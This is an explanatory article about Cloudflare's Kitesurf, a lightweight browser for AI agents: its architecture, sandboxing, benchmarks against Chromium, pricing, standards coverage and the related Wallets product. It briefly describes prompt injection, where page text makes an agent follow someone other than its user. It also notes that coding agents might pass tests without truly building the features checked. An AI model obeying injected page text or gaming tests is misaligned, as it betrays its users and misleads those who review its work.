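# Kitesurf, Cloudflare's browser for AI agents, and the wallets launched with it

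## What did Cloudflare launch in August 2026?

Kitesurf is a web browser for AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions for a user. Cloudflare, a US company whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, announced it on 6 August 2026, and developers could use it that day. Two days earlier, the company had announced Cloudflare Wallets, a separate product that will let agents pay for data and services online. At that point the wallets could not hold money, and customers could only reserve a name for one.

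### Cloudflare, agents and browsers

Cloudflare runs servers that carry traffic between its customers' websites and their visitors. The servers keep copies of pages close to visitors, absorb attacks that flood a site with requests, and block unwanted automated visitors, or bots, if the site's owner wants that. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, describes Cloudflare's network as the largest of its kind, and The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Monetization Gateway for Stablecoin Payments via x402* gives the company's estimate that it handles roughly a fifth of global internet traffic. Many sites pay Cloudflare to keep bots out, and with Kitesurf it also began to offer a browser for bots.

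Cloudflare also rents out computing power through a service called Workers. A developer uploads a program, and Cloudflare runs it on its network whenever a request comes in, so the developer has no server to maintain. Kitesurf itself runs on Workers.

A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent works in repeated steps. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) demonstrates an agent looking up hotel prices in Kyoto on Google Hotels. Sometimes an agent can do such a job through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another. An API request for hotel prices returns a short list of names and numbers instead of a web page. But many sites offer no API, or offer one only to registered customers, and they design their pages for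 people to read. Many of those pages are also nearly empty until a browser runs their JavaScript code, so the agent needs a real browser to get most of the content.

An AI agent does not need a browser window, so it can use a headless browser, which loads pages, runs their code and clicks their buttons without showing anything on a screen. Another program sends the browser commands and collects the results. The usual choice is Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

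### From Browser Run to Kitesurf

Cloudflare already rented out headless browsers through a service called Browser Rendering. On 15 April 2026 it renamed the service Browser Run and added features for agents, though every browser it offered was still Chrome. Customers could now run 120 browsers at once by default, up from 30. They could also send low-level commands directly to a browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which most agent tools rely on, and a person could take over a session when the agent got stuck, for instance at a login page.

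Work on an alternative began the next month. Martinho, Constant and colleagues write in *Introducing Kitesurf* that for years, people at Cloudflare had asked every few months whether the company should build a browser, but had shelved the idea each time because the problems it would solve did not seem to justify the difficulty. In May they asked again and agreed to try. They were inspired by obscura, a headless engine for AI automation written in the programming language Rust, and had an AI agent adapt it to Workers. The first attempts went badly, but once the team supplied a detailed plan and a clear definition of success, the agent produced a prototype that just about worked. AI agents then worked through the browser's features one by one, aiming to pass a public suite of browser tests, while the engineers chose the order, designed the architecture and reviewed the results.

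The launch came twelve weeks after that decision. This is remarkably quick for a browser engine, though Kitesurf uses existing open-source components, including the part of Firefox that interprets a page's styling.

Meanwhile, another group at Cloudflare was working on payments. On 1 July the company opened a waiting list for its Monetization Gateway, which *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) presented as a way for sellers to charge for any web page, dataset or API behind Cloudflare's network. Wallets for the agents that buy from these sellers followed on 4 August.

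Cloudflare announced Kitesurf and the wallets during Agents Week, five days of product news from 3 to 7 August. *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, by Jones, Samborski and Liao, lists 27 items. It places the wallets under Tuesday, among tools for building and running agents, and Kitesurf under Thursday, next to methods for making websites easier for agents to use.

Cloudflare released Kitesurf as a free beta with usage limits for each account. It was an option inside Browser Run, where customers could add "browser=kitesurf" to a request to use the new engine instead of the default, Chromium. Anyone could also enter a web address in a public playground to see how Kitesurf rendered the page.

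Kitesurf's first large update came on 28 September, with Cloudflare's *The road to the agentic browser* (2026). The update added support for WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a page offer agents named functions to call. On a travel site, for example, an agent can call a flight search directly instead of working out which box takes the date. The update also sped up Kitesurf's handling of the DOM, the tree of objects that a browser builds from a page, and added a way to display pages in a text terminal.

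At launch, Martinho and colleagues promised to publish the source code, "hopefully soon". Cloudflare released it three months later, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Open-Sources its Kitesurf Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026). The company announced the release in its changelog on 12 November, in *Kitesurf is now open source* (2026), and published a blog post with the same title the next day. Developers can now read and change the code and test it on their own machines. They can also run a copy under their own Cloudflare account, as Zorz explains in *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare's open-source browser for AI agents* (2026).

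### Why Cloudflare wanted another browser

Martinho and colleagues start from the fact that Chromium's developers designed it for people. It has tabs, themes and extensions, syncs settings across devices, and scrolls smoothly at 60 frames a second. A model needs none of this. Whoever runs the agent cares about how many browsers can work at the same time, what they cost, and how much text each page feeds into the model, since a model can take in only a limited amount at once and its operator usually pays by the amount. An agent can normally still read a page whose layout is slightly wrong, so the team gave up exact rendering in return for a lighter program.

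Tabs and themes are an odd example because a headless browser shows neither, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere. One likely source is that Kitesurf doesn't use a container, the sealed software package in which a cloud company would normally run each copy of a full browser.

The argument from cost is stronger. Martinho and colleagues write that Chromium uses so much memory and processing power that running a separate copy for every agent is prohibitively expensive. They claim this closes large parts of the web to all but the most capable and expensive models, which have the most knowledge stored in them. They seem to reason that an agent without a browser has to rely on what its model learned in training, and that only a very large model has learned enough. If so, cheaper browsers would let agents running on cheaper models use more of the web.

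Cloudflare's own tests support the first part of this. Chromium used 271 MiB of memory to take a screenshot of a typical page from a set of 14, while Kitesurf used 57.8 MiB. There is much less evidence for the wider claim. Martinho and colleagues don't give a price for a Chromium session or name any application that had to do without one, and Browser Run's customers could already open 120 Chromium browsers at a time. Cloudflare also stands to benefit, because it pays for the machines behind Browser Run. Martinho and colleagues openly say that a lighter engine lowers the company's costs as well as its customers'.

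Security also influenced the decision. People mostly visit sites they trust, but an agent visits any site its task leads it to, so the team designed Kitesurf to treat every page as potentially hostile and to start every session fresh. Martinho and colleagues also name prompt injection, a danger older browsers did not face, in which text on a page makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user.

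The team says it built Kitesurf when it did because Workers had only recently become capable of running a browser. Workers could now reliably run WebAssembly, a compact code format that lets programs written in languages such as Rust run where JavaScript runs. It had also gained Dynamic Workers, which a running program can create on demand. Kitesurf uses these to keep pages separate, and Martinho and colleagues say they could not have built it without Dynamic Workers.

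Demand had grown at the same time. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, said in an interview for *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) that bots made up around 57% of web traffic. That figure includes bots of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how many AI agents are browsing.

### The browser does not pay from the wallet

Cloudflare did not announce a single product in which an agent shops in Kitesurf and pays from its Cloudflare wallet. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* does not mention Kitesurf, and Martinho and colleagues do not mention wallets or paying. Readers could easily connect the two, because Roberts described the wallets in Fortune as a service to equip an AI agent "to go shopping", and news of the browser followed two days later.

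The purchases Papper describes are also very different from ordinary shopping, because they are for data, online content, API access and the use of AI models. Papper writes that to try a new API at present, an agent often has to get through a login page designed for people, ask a person to add a payment method and then generate a key. With a wallet, the agent could attach a payment of a few cents to the request itself. It would not need a browser, because the purchase involves no web page. Kitesurf is useful when a site offers only pages designed for people.

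Roberts also reports that Cohen expects the first users to be developers and AI companies that want to buy data. Ordinary consumers would follow later, if somebody builds shopping agents that are easy to use.

Still, the misreading has some basis in how Cloudflare presents its plans. On the day it launched Kitesurf, it also published a post about an internet that is "readable, discoverable, callable, and payable" for agents, and both a browser and a wallet fit into that plan. A developer could presumably write an agent that uses the two together once the wallets work, but as of August the wallets were not yet working.

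### What customers could use, from August to December

On 4 August, customers could reserve a handle, a readable name for a Cloudflare account at the address cloudflare.pay. The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents* (2026) reported the same day that funding and payments would come later, and The Defiant's *Cloudflare Launches Stablecoin Wallets for AI Agents, Opens cloudflare.pay Handles* gave the timing as "in the coming months".

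According to Cloudflare's wallet documentation of 19 August, each account can reserve one handle for free. The reservation creates a public page that shows only the handle, and it signs the account up for a notice when the wallets open. The holder cannot yet send, receive or hold funds, and is not guaranteed a wallet later. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that people were already complaining before the end of August about squatting, the practice of taking names that somebody else might want.

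In *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, Grigera Naón (2026) wrote on 30 September that the August release lets agents spend from a linked wallet. This seems to conflict with the documentation, and probably describes the design rather than what customers could do. On 30 September, Cloudflare did open a closed beta of the Monetization Gateway to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits among the first sellers. Their buyers need a wallet, but it doesn't have to be one of Cloudflare's, because the gateway uses an open payment protocol, x402.

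As of early December 2026, Kitesurf is available through Browser Run and as published code, but Cloudflare still calls it "experimental and under heavy development". Chromium remains Browser Run's default, according to Cloudflare's *Kitesurf* documentation. Cloudflare does not appear to have announced that its wallets can hold or spend money. Rohin Lohe, the gateway's product manager, told Grigera Naón that the company plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

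## How does Kitesurf load, run and draw a web page?

Kitesurf divides the work of a browser among four programs, each running as a separate Worker on Cloudflare's network. The Engine takes commands from the agent's software. PageScript reads the page and runs its scripts, PageRenderer draws it, and SandboxOutbound makes every request to the internet. Martinho and colleagues described this design in their launch post, and the code Cloudflare published in November follows it. In *Kitesurf: Cloudflare's browser built for AI agents*, the developer Flavio Copes (2026) lists separate packages for the Engine, PageScript, PageRenderer, and the Rust code that handles layout and painting.

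Workers runs each program in its own isolate, a small execution space inside V8, the JavaScript engine that Chrome also uses. Code in one isolate cannot read another's memory. Cloudflare can start and discard an isolate quickly because it does not have to boot a container with a full browser inside. The rest of the design depends on this speed, which makes it practical to give every page its own isolate.

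### The Engine takes the command

An agent's software can get a picture of a web page, such as a Wikipedia article, with a single HTTP request, which Cloudflare calls a Quick Action. For a longer task, it opens a lasting connection and sends a series of commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), such as to load an address, list the elements on the page, click at certain coordinates or return an image. The AI model rarely writes these commands itself. In the setup that Cloudflare documents, a program called chrome-devtools-mcp gives the model a list of browser tools and turns each tool call into CDP commands.

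Either way, the request goes to the Engine, the only part of Kitesurf that outside software can reach. The Engine stores the state of each session and passes the work on to the other components. In most browsers, "engine" means the code that interprets and draws pages, but Kitesurf's Engine does neither, and Martinho and colleagues call it the simplest of the components.

The team chose CDP because so many tools already use it. A developer who controls Chromium with Puppeteer or Playwright, two libraries for automating browsers, can switch to Kitesurf by changing the address the program connects to. But Kitesurf supports only part of the protocol, and the gaps can be easy to miss. Copes connected with Puppeteer and took a correct screenshot of a homepage, with its fonts, images and two columns in place. Copes then doubled the pixel density setting to get a sharper image. The program ran as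 before, but the image was still 1,280 by 800 pixels.

The published Engine does not check who is connecting. Browser Run's customers identify themselves with an API token, but a developer who deploys a copy of the Engine has to add a login. One option is Cloudflare Access, the company's service for restricting who can open an application. Copes warns that the copy gets a public address that is easy to guess. Without a login, strangers could browse the web through it and the owner would be billed for their use.

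### SandboxOutbound fetches the files

The Engine cannot download the article directly, so it requests the main document and its scripts through SandboxOutbound. Once the page is running, PageScript uses the same route for stylesheets, images, fonts and any data that the page's own scripts request. Martinho and colleagues write that Dynamic Workers enforce this restriction. PageScript therefore has no direct network connection that the untrusted code it runs could misuse.

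Because Kitesurf has one exit, it can apply the web's rules in one place. The main set is CORS (cross-origin resource sharing), which governs what a script may read from other sites. A script on a recipe site can send a request to a bank's server, but the browser lets the script read the response only if the bank's server permits it. Chromium applies these rules automatically, but Kitesurf has to apply them itself because Workers began as a platform for server programs, which don't need them.

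SandboxOutbound also keeps a separate cookie jar for each page. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site uses to recognise a returning visitor, including one who has logged in. Tabs in an ordinary browser share cookies, so a hostile page in one tab can sometimes trigger a request to a site where the user is logged in, and the browser attaches that site's cookies. With separate jars, the hostile page's requests don't carry cookies from the other page.

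When a request breaks Kitesurf's policy, SandboxOutbound returns a 403, the standard web code for "forbidden". Martinho and colleagues don't list everything the policy blocks. It probably blocks addresses inside Cloudflare's own network, which a malicious page could otherwise use the browser to probe.

SandboxOutbound also adds the headers that sites expect from a browser. When Copes queried the public playground, the response listed the browser as Kitesurf 0.0.1, but its user-agent string, which identifies a browser to websites, matched Chrome 145 on Linux.

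### PageScript builds the page and runs its code

For every page, Kitesurf creates a new Dynamic Worker and runs PageScript in it. Many pages contain frames, which are smaller pages inside the main one, often from a different company. A shop's card form is a common example. Kitesurf gives a frame its own PageScript isolate if Chromium would run it in a separate process.

PageScript starts with a blank document and a clean global object, which holds the page's global JavaScript variables. It then turns the article's HTML into a DOM, using parts of Blitz, a modular open-source browser engine. Stylo, Firefox's styling code, works out which style rules apply to each element, so that a heading comes out large and a hidden menu stays hidden.

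Next, PageScript runs the page's scripts in the same isolate. Kitesurf does not need its own JavaScript engine for most of this work, because every Worker already runs in V8. PageScript also runs WebAssembly supplied by the page. As a playful last test, Martinho and colleagues successfully ran a browser version of the 1993 game Doom that Cloudflare had put online a few years earlier.

Blitz and Stylo are Rust programs, and Kitesurf runs them as WebAssembly. The team used Rust wherever possible because a tool called wasm-bindgen compiles Rust directly for Workers. C and C++ programs usually need Emscripten, which adds imitations of the system functions those programs call. Martinho and colleagues found that these additions can make the result large and slow.

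A page's scripts therefore share an isolate with the Kitesurf code that implements the page, as Copes points out. A hostile script that exploited a bug in that code could probably corrupt its own page. It would still have to break out of the isolate to reach anyone else's page, and SandboxOutbound would still be its only way to the network. Chromium generally adds another barrier by running different sites in separate operating-system processes. Kitesurf doesn't give each page its own process and relies on Workers for isolation. None of this protects the model from prompt injection, because the agent still reads the hostile text.

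### Why eval needs a second JavaScript engine

Some pages build code as text while they run, then execute it with a JavaScript function called eval. Workers blocks eval for security reasons. This was a serious obstacle for a browser, which has to run code it receives from elsewhere.

Dynamic Workers solve most of the problem, because a program can supply code when it creates one. The Engine fetches a page's scripts while it sets the page up, so Kitesurf probably runs ordinary scripts this way, without eval. That would also explain why Martinho and colleagues consider Dynamic Workers indispensable.

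The same trick fails for eval itself. Suppose a page sets a variable called "price" to 20 and then calls eval on the text "price * 2", which should return 40. If Kitesurf sent that text to a new isolate, the code would fail because the variable exists only in the old one. Martinho and colleagues say they didn't use another isolate because it would have no access to the page's global object.

Martinho and colleagues turned to Boa, a JavaScript engine that other developers had written in Rust. Kitesurf compiles Boa to WebAssembly and passes it the text given to eval. They admit that running one JavaScript engine inside another is not optimal, but it works well enough for the occasional eval they encounter. They plan to drop Boa when Workers supports eval directly.

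That had not happened by November. Zorz reports that Boa is a last resort for scripts that cannot run in Dynamic Workers, and Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Open-Sources Kitesurf, Its Lightweight Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026) also describes it as a fallback. Copes, who updated the post after the code came out, confirms that Workers still blocks eval and that code runs more slowly in Boa than in V8. A site that runs much of its code through eval could therefore be slow in Kitesurf, though using eval once during loading should make little difference.

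### PageRenderer draws the picture

PageScript now holds a finished page, but no picture of it exists yet. An agent that needs only the HTML can stop here. For a screenshot, the Engine calls PageRenderer's renderFrame() function by remote procedure call (RPC), a feature of Workers that lets one Worker use a function in another almost as if both were part of one program.

PageRenderer gets the "scene", an object that describes the page after layout, from PageScript. It loads Kitesurf's built-in fonts and images from Cloudflare's storage for files that come with a Worker. The Parley library picks the fonts, turns characters into letter shapes and breaks the text into lines. A module of Blitz then paints everything into a grid of pixels. PageRenderer encodes the grid as a PNG or JPEG and returns it to the Engine, which sends it to the agent. If the agent asked for a PDF, another Rust library,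 Krilla, produces it.

These steps repeat in a longer session. When the agent clicks a button, PageScript runs the code the page attached to that button, the DOM changes, and the Engine requests another frame. Kitesurf does all its painting in software, without a graphics chip, and Martinho and colleagues attribute most of its lag behind Chromium to drawing and image encoding.

### What happens when something fails

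PageRenderer keeps nothing between calls except a disposable cache. If renderFrame() fails or gets stuck, the Engine kills the renderer, starts a new one and repeats the call. The scene is still in PageScript and the session is still in the Engine, so the agent loses no work, only a little time.

This is the main reason the team wanted components to be stateless, meaning they keep no information from one request to the next. A stateless program can restart after a crash without anyone having to reconstruct the information it held. Cloudflare can also run a thousand copies when many agents connect at once and remove them afterwards, without keeping idle browsers running in between.

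Martinho and colleagues write that every component except the Engine is stateless. PageScript seems to be an exception, because they also describe it as a long-lived isolate that holds the page's DOM and global object, which change as the agent works. If PageScript crashed after an agent had filled in half a form, the Engine could presumably reload the page, but the text in the form would be lost unless Kitesurf had saved it elsewhere. They describe killing a component and repeating its work only for the renderer. PageScript is better described as "disposable", because Kitesurf can discard it at the end of a task without affecting any other page. The design suits short jobs, and they advise using Chromium for a ten-minute session that has to stay logged in.

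The team also decided that any failure should lead to a blank frame or a missing element, and never to "a dead session". Each component catches errors where it meets the next one, substitutes something safe and empty, and writes a log entry. This is sensible for a browser because web pages are full of mistakes. However, an agent that receives a blank image may not be able to tell whether the page is blank or the drawing failed. For example, it might report that a shop has no products when Kitesurf had failed to draw them.

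Copes therefore recommends checking every result against the task. If an agent is collecting prices, its software should check that the prices are there. If the agent is submitting a form, the software should look for the confirmation. When a check fails, the software can repeat the job in Chromium. Repeating a job needs care if the job has an effect outside the browser, because a form may have gone through even if the confirmation did not appear.

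A Rust program "panics" when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and on Workers a panic used to make the whole running instance unusable. On 22 April, after working with the developers of wasm-bindgen, Cloudflare (2026) announced a fix in *Making Rust Workers reliable* that lets programs recover from a panic. The first commit to Kitesurf followed in May. Martinho and colleagues don't mention the fix, but a browser made mostly of Rust components would have been much harder to keep running without it.

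### Twelve weeks with AI agents

Nico Burns, who created Blitz, had worked on it for two and a half years when Kitesurf appeared, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Announces Kitesurf, a Browser Engine for Agents*. Burns did not work on Kitesurf but had heard that Cloudflare planned to contribute its changes back to Blitz. Cloudflare's team still had to connect Blitz to the other ready-made parts, make Workers behave like a browser for the scripts on a page, answer CDP commands and control network access.

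The makers of obscura, the engine that inspired Kitesurf, advertise it as having "no Chrome, no Node.js, no dependencies". Martinho and colleagues do not say whether any of obscura's code remains in Kitesurf. The plan that rescued the early port to Workers defined success in enough detail for the AI agent to keep trying without supervision, asking questions when it got stuck.

The Web Platform Tests (WPT), an enormous suite shared by browser makers, mostly defined success for the full browser. A typical test covers one small point in a web standard. For example, if a script takes an element already on the page and adds it somewhere else, the browser should move the element, not copy it. A computer can check this without human help, so an AI agent can change the code, run the tests, see which still fail and try again. Kitesurf passed more than 215,000 of these tests at launch.

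The engineers handled the architecture and the reviews themselves, which was reasonable because tests cover some decisions much better than others. It is much harder to write a test showing that no page can ever access another page's data than one showing that an element moved correctly, and a browser with that kind of security flaw could still score very well on tests.

Passing the WPT also does not guarantee that real websites work. Copes explains that a site combines thousands of small behaviours with scripts from other companies and unusual styling, and any combination can go wrong. AI agents that write the code may also find a way to pass a test without properly building the feature it checks. Martinho and colleagues don't report any such case, but a second kind of test makes one easier to catch.

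The team's second check tested Kitesurf on real websites, using Chromium as the reference. A Puppeteer script carried out a task in several steps, such as opening a page, typing a search and choosing a result. The team ran the same script in both browsers, since both accept CDP commands. It then compared whether the script's assertions held in each browser, and how the two browsers' images differed after every step.

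The images matter because a script can succeed on a broken page. If a menu opens over the search results in Kitesurf and stays there, the script may still find the right link in the DOM and click it, so every expectation holds. An agent that works from screenshots, however, would not see the link. Comparing the images exposes the fault, and comparing them at every step shows where it began.

Somebody still has to decide which differences between Kitesurf and Chromium count as faults. A news site may show a different story or advertisement on each visit, and the team had already decided that Kitesurf's rendering need not match Chromium's exactly. Martinho and colleagues don't say how many sites they tested or how often the results differed, so their account doesn't show how reliable Kitesurf is on real sites.

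Human review still limits how fast the project can take in new code. When Cloudflare published the source in November, it invited contributions but warned that the team had limited capacity to review them. Before submitting a change, outside developers must open an issue describing the problem and have a maintainer vouch for them. Copes advises including a small page that reproduces the fault, so maintainers have something to test.

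### Changes since the launch

The September update kept this basic structure. It added the DOM, terminal and WebMCP features that Cloudflare announced and, according to Linuxiac, more web APIs and compatibility fixes.

DOM speed affects nearly everything Kitesurf does. Scripts on a modern page may create thousands of elements before there is anything to read, and an agent then searches the same tree for buttons and text. Cloudflare's documentation for Kitesurf still lists the timings from August, so it doesn't show how much time the faster code saves. Terminal rendering displays a page in a text window like the ones where many programmers now run their coding agents. A developer could use it to see what the agent sees without opening a graphical browser.

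Cloudflare's *Changelog* reports that Kitesurf sessions now support WebMCP, which Browser Run previously supported only in experimental sessions running a beta version of Chrome. Both kinds of session use the draft standard's interface, an object called document.modelContext. An agent can list a page's functions and call them through CDP. Because those functions are part of the page's code, they should run in PageScript like any other script, and the agent can get its answer without PageRenderer drawing anything.

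## How does Kitesurf compare with Chromium?

In Cloudflare's tests, Kitesurf used at most a third of Chromium's processor time and at most about a fifth of its memory, but took nearly twice as long to finish. Kitesurf passes only a small part of the web's shared test suite, and Cloudflare recommends Chromium for some kinds of sites.

### The launch test

Cloudflare gave both browsers two jobs, taking a screenshot of a page and returning its HTML. It ran them as Quick Actions on 14 web addresses, five times over, and took the medians. The Chromium browsers came from a "warm pool", meaning that they were already running when the request arrived. Martinho and colleagues published these results:

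| Job | Measure | Kitesurf | Chromium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Processor time | 380 ms | 1,173 ms | Chromium uses 3.1 times as much |
| HTML | Processor time | 229 ms | 877 ms | Chromium uses 3.8 times as much |
| Screenshot | Memory | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB | Chromium uses 4.7 times as much |
| HTML | Memory | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB | Chromium uses 7.0 times as much |
| Screenshot | Elapsed time | 1,148 ms | 637 ms | Kitesurf takes 1.8 times as long |
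| HTML | Elapsed time | 820 ms | 472 ms | Kitesurf takes 1.7 times as long |

Processor time is the total time that all processor cores spend working, so two cores that are both busy for one second use two seconds of processor time. Elapsed time is how long the customer waits.

*Cloudflare Kitesurf* (Nugraha, 2026) names most of the 14 pages. They include Hacker News, Wikipedia, the developer reference MDN, three news sites (The Guardian, El Mundo and RTP), and five versions of TodoMVC, a to-do list app that programmers use to compare ways of building web apps. Nugraha, who writes for a company that sells AI customer-service agents, considers the pages a reasonable test of whether a browser can extract an article, but a poor test of whether it can get through a checkout.

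Even this small sample is good evidence about memory on simple pages, because a gap of five to seven times is too large to be chance. The gap also has a plausible cause. Chromium uses about the same memory for both jobs, which Nugraha attributes to its loading a whole browser even when no picture is needed. Kitesurf uses about a third less memory when it has nothing to draw.

The results are a weaker guide to the rest of the web. Cloudflare built the browser and chose the pages, several of which are on its list of sites that Kitesurf renders correctly. It reports medians without a range, so the results don't show how slow the slowest pages were. Cloudflare published the addresses so others could repeat the test, but no independent group appears to have done so. The Kitesurf site now has a page for tracking newer benchmarks, though Cloudflare's documentation still gave the launch figures in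 mid-November.

The warm pool reduces Chromium's elapsed time. Martinho and colleagues explain that Chromium has a just-in-time compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into fast machine code, and that a compiler that has "already seen this page" will be faster than a renderer starting cold. If Chromium had loaded the same pages before, the test favored it more than an agent's first visit to a new site would. But Browser Run's customers do get Chromium from a warm pool, so the comparison is close to what they would experience. The browsers waiting in the pool also use memory, which the table probably doesn't include.

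### Where the extra time goes

Martinho and colleagues blame most of the delay on drawing the page and encoding the image, but their figures don't fit this very well. Kitesurf was 511 milliseconds slower than Chromium when it took a screenshot, and still 348 milliseconds slower when it only returned HTML, which involves no drawing. Subtracting medians is rough, but it suggests that about two thirds of the delay comes from something else.

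Kitesurf took 1,148 milliseconds to produce a screenshot but used the processor for only 380 of them. It probably spent much of the rest waiting for files to download, for isolates to start or for one component to respond to another. Chromium used 1,173 milliseconds of processor time but finished in 637 milliseconds, so it must have kept nearly two cores busy on average. It does far more work than Kitesurf but finishes sooner because it does much of that work in parallel. If this reading is right, faster drawing code alone won't let Kitesurf match Chromium's speed.

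### How many sessions fit on one machine

If nothing else used memory, a machine with 16 GiB (16,384 MiB) could hold about 283 Kitesurf screenshot sessions at 57.8 MiB each, or 60 Chromium sessions at 271.0 MiB each. For HTML sessions, it could hold about 415 with Kitesurf or 59 with Chromium.

The machine could take screenshots about three times as fast with Kitesurf, rather than nearly five, because it would run out of processor capacity before memory. Keeping 283 Kitesurf sessions constantly busy would take more than 90 cores, far more than usually come with 16 GiB of memory. A core that did nothing else could produce roughly 9,500 screenshots an hour with Kitesurf and 3,100 with Chromium.

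Memory matters more when many agents each keep a page open while their models generate the next action. The launch test didn't cover this case, since each job ended as soon as it had a result. In one example that Nugraha reports from a Cloudflare screenshot, an open session on Wikipedia's main page used 69.5 MB with developer tools attached. At that size, around 240 sessions would fit in 16 GiB. Cloudflare gives no comparable figure for Chromium, and a heavier page could need much more memory in either browser.

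### What customers pay

Cloudflare's *Pricing* gives Browser Run customers on the Workers Paid plan 10 browser hours a month and charges $0.09 for each additional hour. A browser hour is elapsed time, so the slower engine costs more at this rate. The price list has no charge for memory or processor time, although Cloudflare's documentation says they "drive your bill".

If each screenshot takes the median time from the launch test, 1,000 screenshots would take 1,148 seconds (about 19 minutes) and cost 2.9 cents with Kitesurf, compared with 637 seconds and 1.6 cents with Chromium. A million screenshots would cost $28.70 with Kitesurf and $15.93 with Chromium, before subtracting the included hours. Nugraha did the same calculation and warned that Cloudflare may not measure billed time exactly as it measured time in the test.

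A customer who took only those 1,000 screenshots would pay nothing extra for either browser, because the 10 included hours would cover about 31,000 screenshots in Kitesurf or 56,000 in Chromium. Cloudflare rounds the monthly total to the nearest hour.

For longer sessions, customers also pay $2.00 a month for each simultaneous browser above 10, based on the average of their daily peaks. The difference in speed matters less in these sessions because an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model. If an agent reads the HTML of ten pages and its model takes five seconds to respond to each, the session lasts about 58 seconds in Kitesurf and 55 in Chromium.

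All this is hypothetical for now, because Kitesurf still appears to be free. Cloudflare has not announced a price in its changelog since the launch, and its price list dates from April, before any of Kitesurf's code was written. To match Chromium's cost per screenshot, Cloudflare would have to charge about 5 cents an hour for Kitesurf, or bill for processor time instead.

Until then, the savings go mainly to Cloudflare. Customers might benefit indirectly if cheaper sessions let the company offer more of them. Cloudflare has raised the default limit on the Workers Paid plan from 120 simultaneous browsers to 200, and the limit on Quick Actions from 10 a second to 30. But these limits apply to Browser Run in general, and Cloudflare doesn't credit Kitesurf for the increases.

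### How much of the web's standards Kitesurf supports

Each file in the Web Platform Tests checks one feature and may contain many smaller checks called subtests. Cloudflare's launch figure of 215,000 counts subtests. Counting subtests instead of files makes a big difference to the score. On 5 May, in the first run with usable counts, Cloudflare recorded passes on 776 of 1,605 subtests, but only 3 of the 24 files passed completely.

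The whole suite is much larger. Servo (2023), an independent browser engine project, put it at more than 52,000 tests and nearly two million subtests. Ladybird (2025), another project building a browser from scratch, passed 1,964,649 subtests in October 2025, just over 90% of the total, so the suite then had about 2.18 million subtests. Kitesurf passed roughly 10% of that total at launch.

According to Nugraha, Cloudflare's documentation listed a count above 235,000, or about 11%, by late August. It still listed the same number in mid-November, even though the September release had added web features. Either progress had slowed sharply or nobody had updated the page. Nugraha notes that Cloudflare's chart shows a few large jumps earlier on and a five-week pause at around 176,000, which suggests that the team completed whole areas at a time.

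Cloudflare also publishes scores for individual areas, and these look much better:

| Area | What it covers | Subtests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Selecting text on a page | 99% |
| Encoding | Turning stored bytes into readable characters | 99% |
| DOM | The tree of objects that scripts read and change | 97% |
| SVG | Drawings made of lines and shapes | 97% |
| HTML | The structure and built-in elements of a page | 96% |
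| CORS | Rules for reading data from other sites | 95% |
| XHR | An older way for scripts to request data | 95% |
| URL | Reading and handling web addresses | 83% |

Both sets of figures can be true, because the suite covers many areas that are missing from this list, some of which an agent rarely needs. But Cloudflare doesn't say how many subtests each percentage is based on, so it is hard to tell whether the 97% covers every DOM test or only those the team selected. The list also has no scores for Chromium.

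An early report, Cloudflare's *Kitesurf WPT report* (2026), covers a run of 226 tests on 5 June. Kitesurf passed 157 of them, or 69%. A higher number, 216 (96%), matched expectations, because the expectations included known failures. Matching expectations helps programmers check whether a change has broken something, but it doesn't measure how complete a browser is.

The total is also a poor measure of how many websites work. Browser developers add tests where they need them, without trying to balance the suite. Encoding tests make up a large share because they are easy to generate, so Kitesurf's 99% pass rate on them may account for a good part of its total. A single update to the suite can also change the total. Ladybird gained 111,431 passes in a month, mostly because the suite had grown by 100,751 subtests.

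Still, 11% is low for a browser that is meant to open any site. Apple requires 90% before it will consider allowing another company's browser engine on iPhones, according to Ladybird. Kitesurf doesn't need to reach that if agents use it only for sites that work.

### Which sites work and which do not

At launch, Cloudflare said that Kitesurf correctly displayed Wikipedia, Hacker News, the Cloudflare Blog and "much of the Cloudflare dashboard". It also handled TodoMVC, a sample to-do list app, in plain JavaScript and in the React, Vue, Angular and Preact frameworks. The framework results are encouraging because many sites use these frameworks, but a to-do list is far simpler than a typical commercial site. The dashboard, a large application, is the most demanding example, and Cloudflare claims only partial success with it.

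Martinho and colleagues recommended Chromium for four kinds of job:

- **Video.** Kitesurf can't play it.
- **WebGL.** This standard lets a page draw 3D graphics, usually with the computer's graphics chip. Some maps and product viewers depend on it. Doom presumably ran without it because the game is old enough to do its own drawing in software.
- **Some bot challenges.** When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports. Browsers differ enough in how they do this for a site to treat the list as a fingerprint. Kitesurf can't reproduce the fingerprint of an ordinary browser, so it fails challenges that check for one.
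- **Long logged-in sessions.** Kitesurf's disposable design makes these difficult.

Cloudflare's documentation listed the same four limits in mid-November, so the September update made Kitesurf faster and added features but removed none of the limits. The last one is probably the most serious, because an agent often has to log in before it can do anything useful, such as checking an order. Chromium sessions in Browser Run don't stay open forever either. eesel AI's *Cloudflare Kitesurf alternatives* (2026) reports that they close after 60 seconds without activity, which customers can extend to ten minutes.

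Kitesurf's inexact drawing is a less obvious weakness. Martinho and colleagues accept it, but they list better screenshots among their priorities because language models "can often work better from an image" than from the text. A misplaced button may not matter to an agent that reads HTML, but an agent that clicks on coordinates from a screenshot could click in the wrong place.

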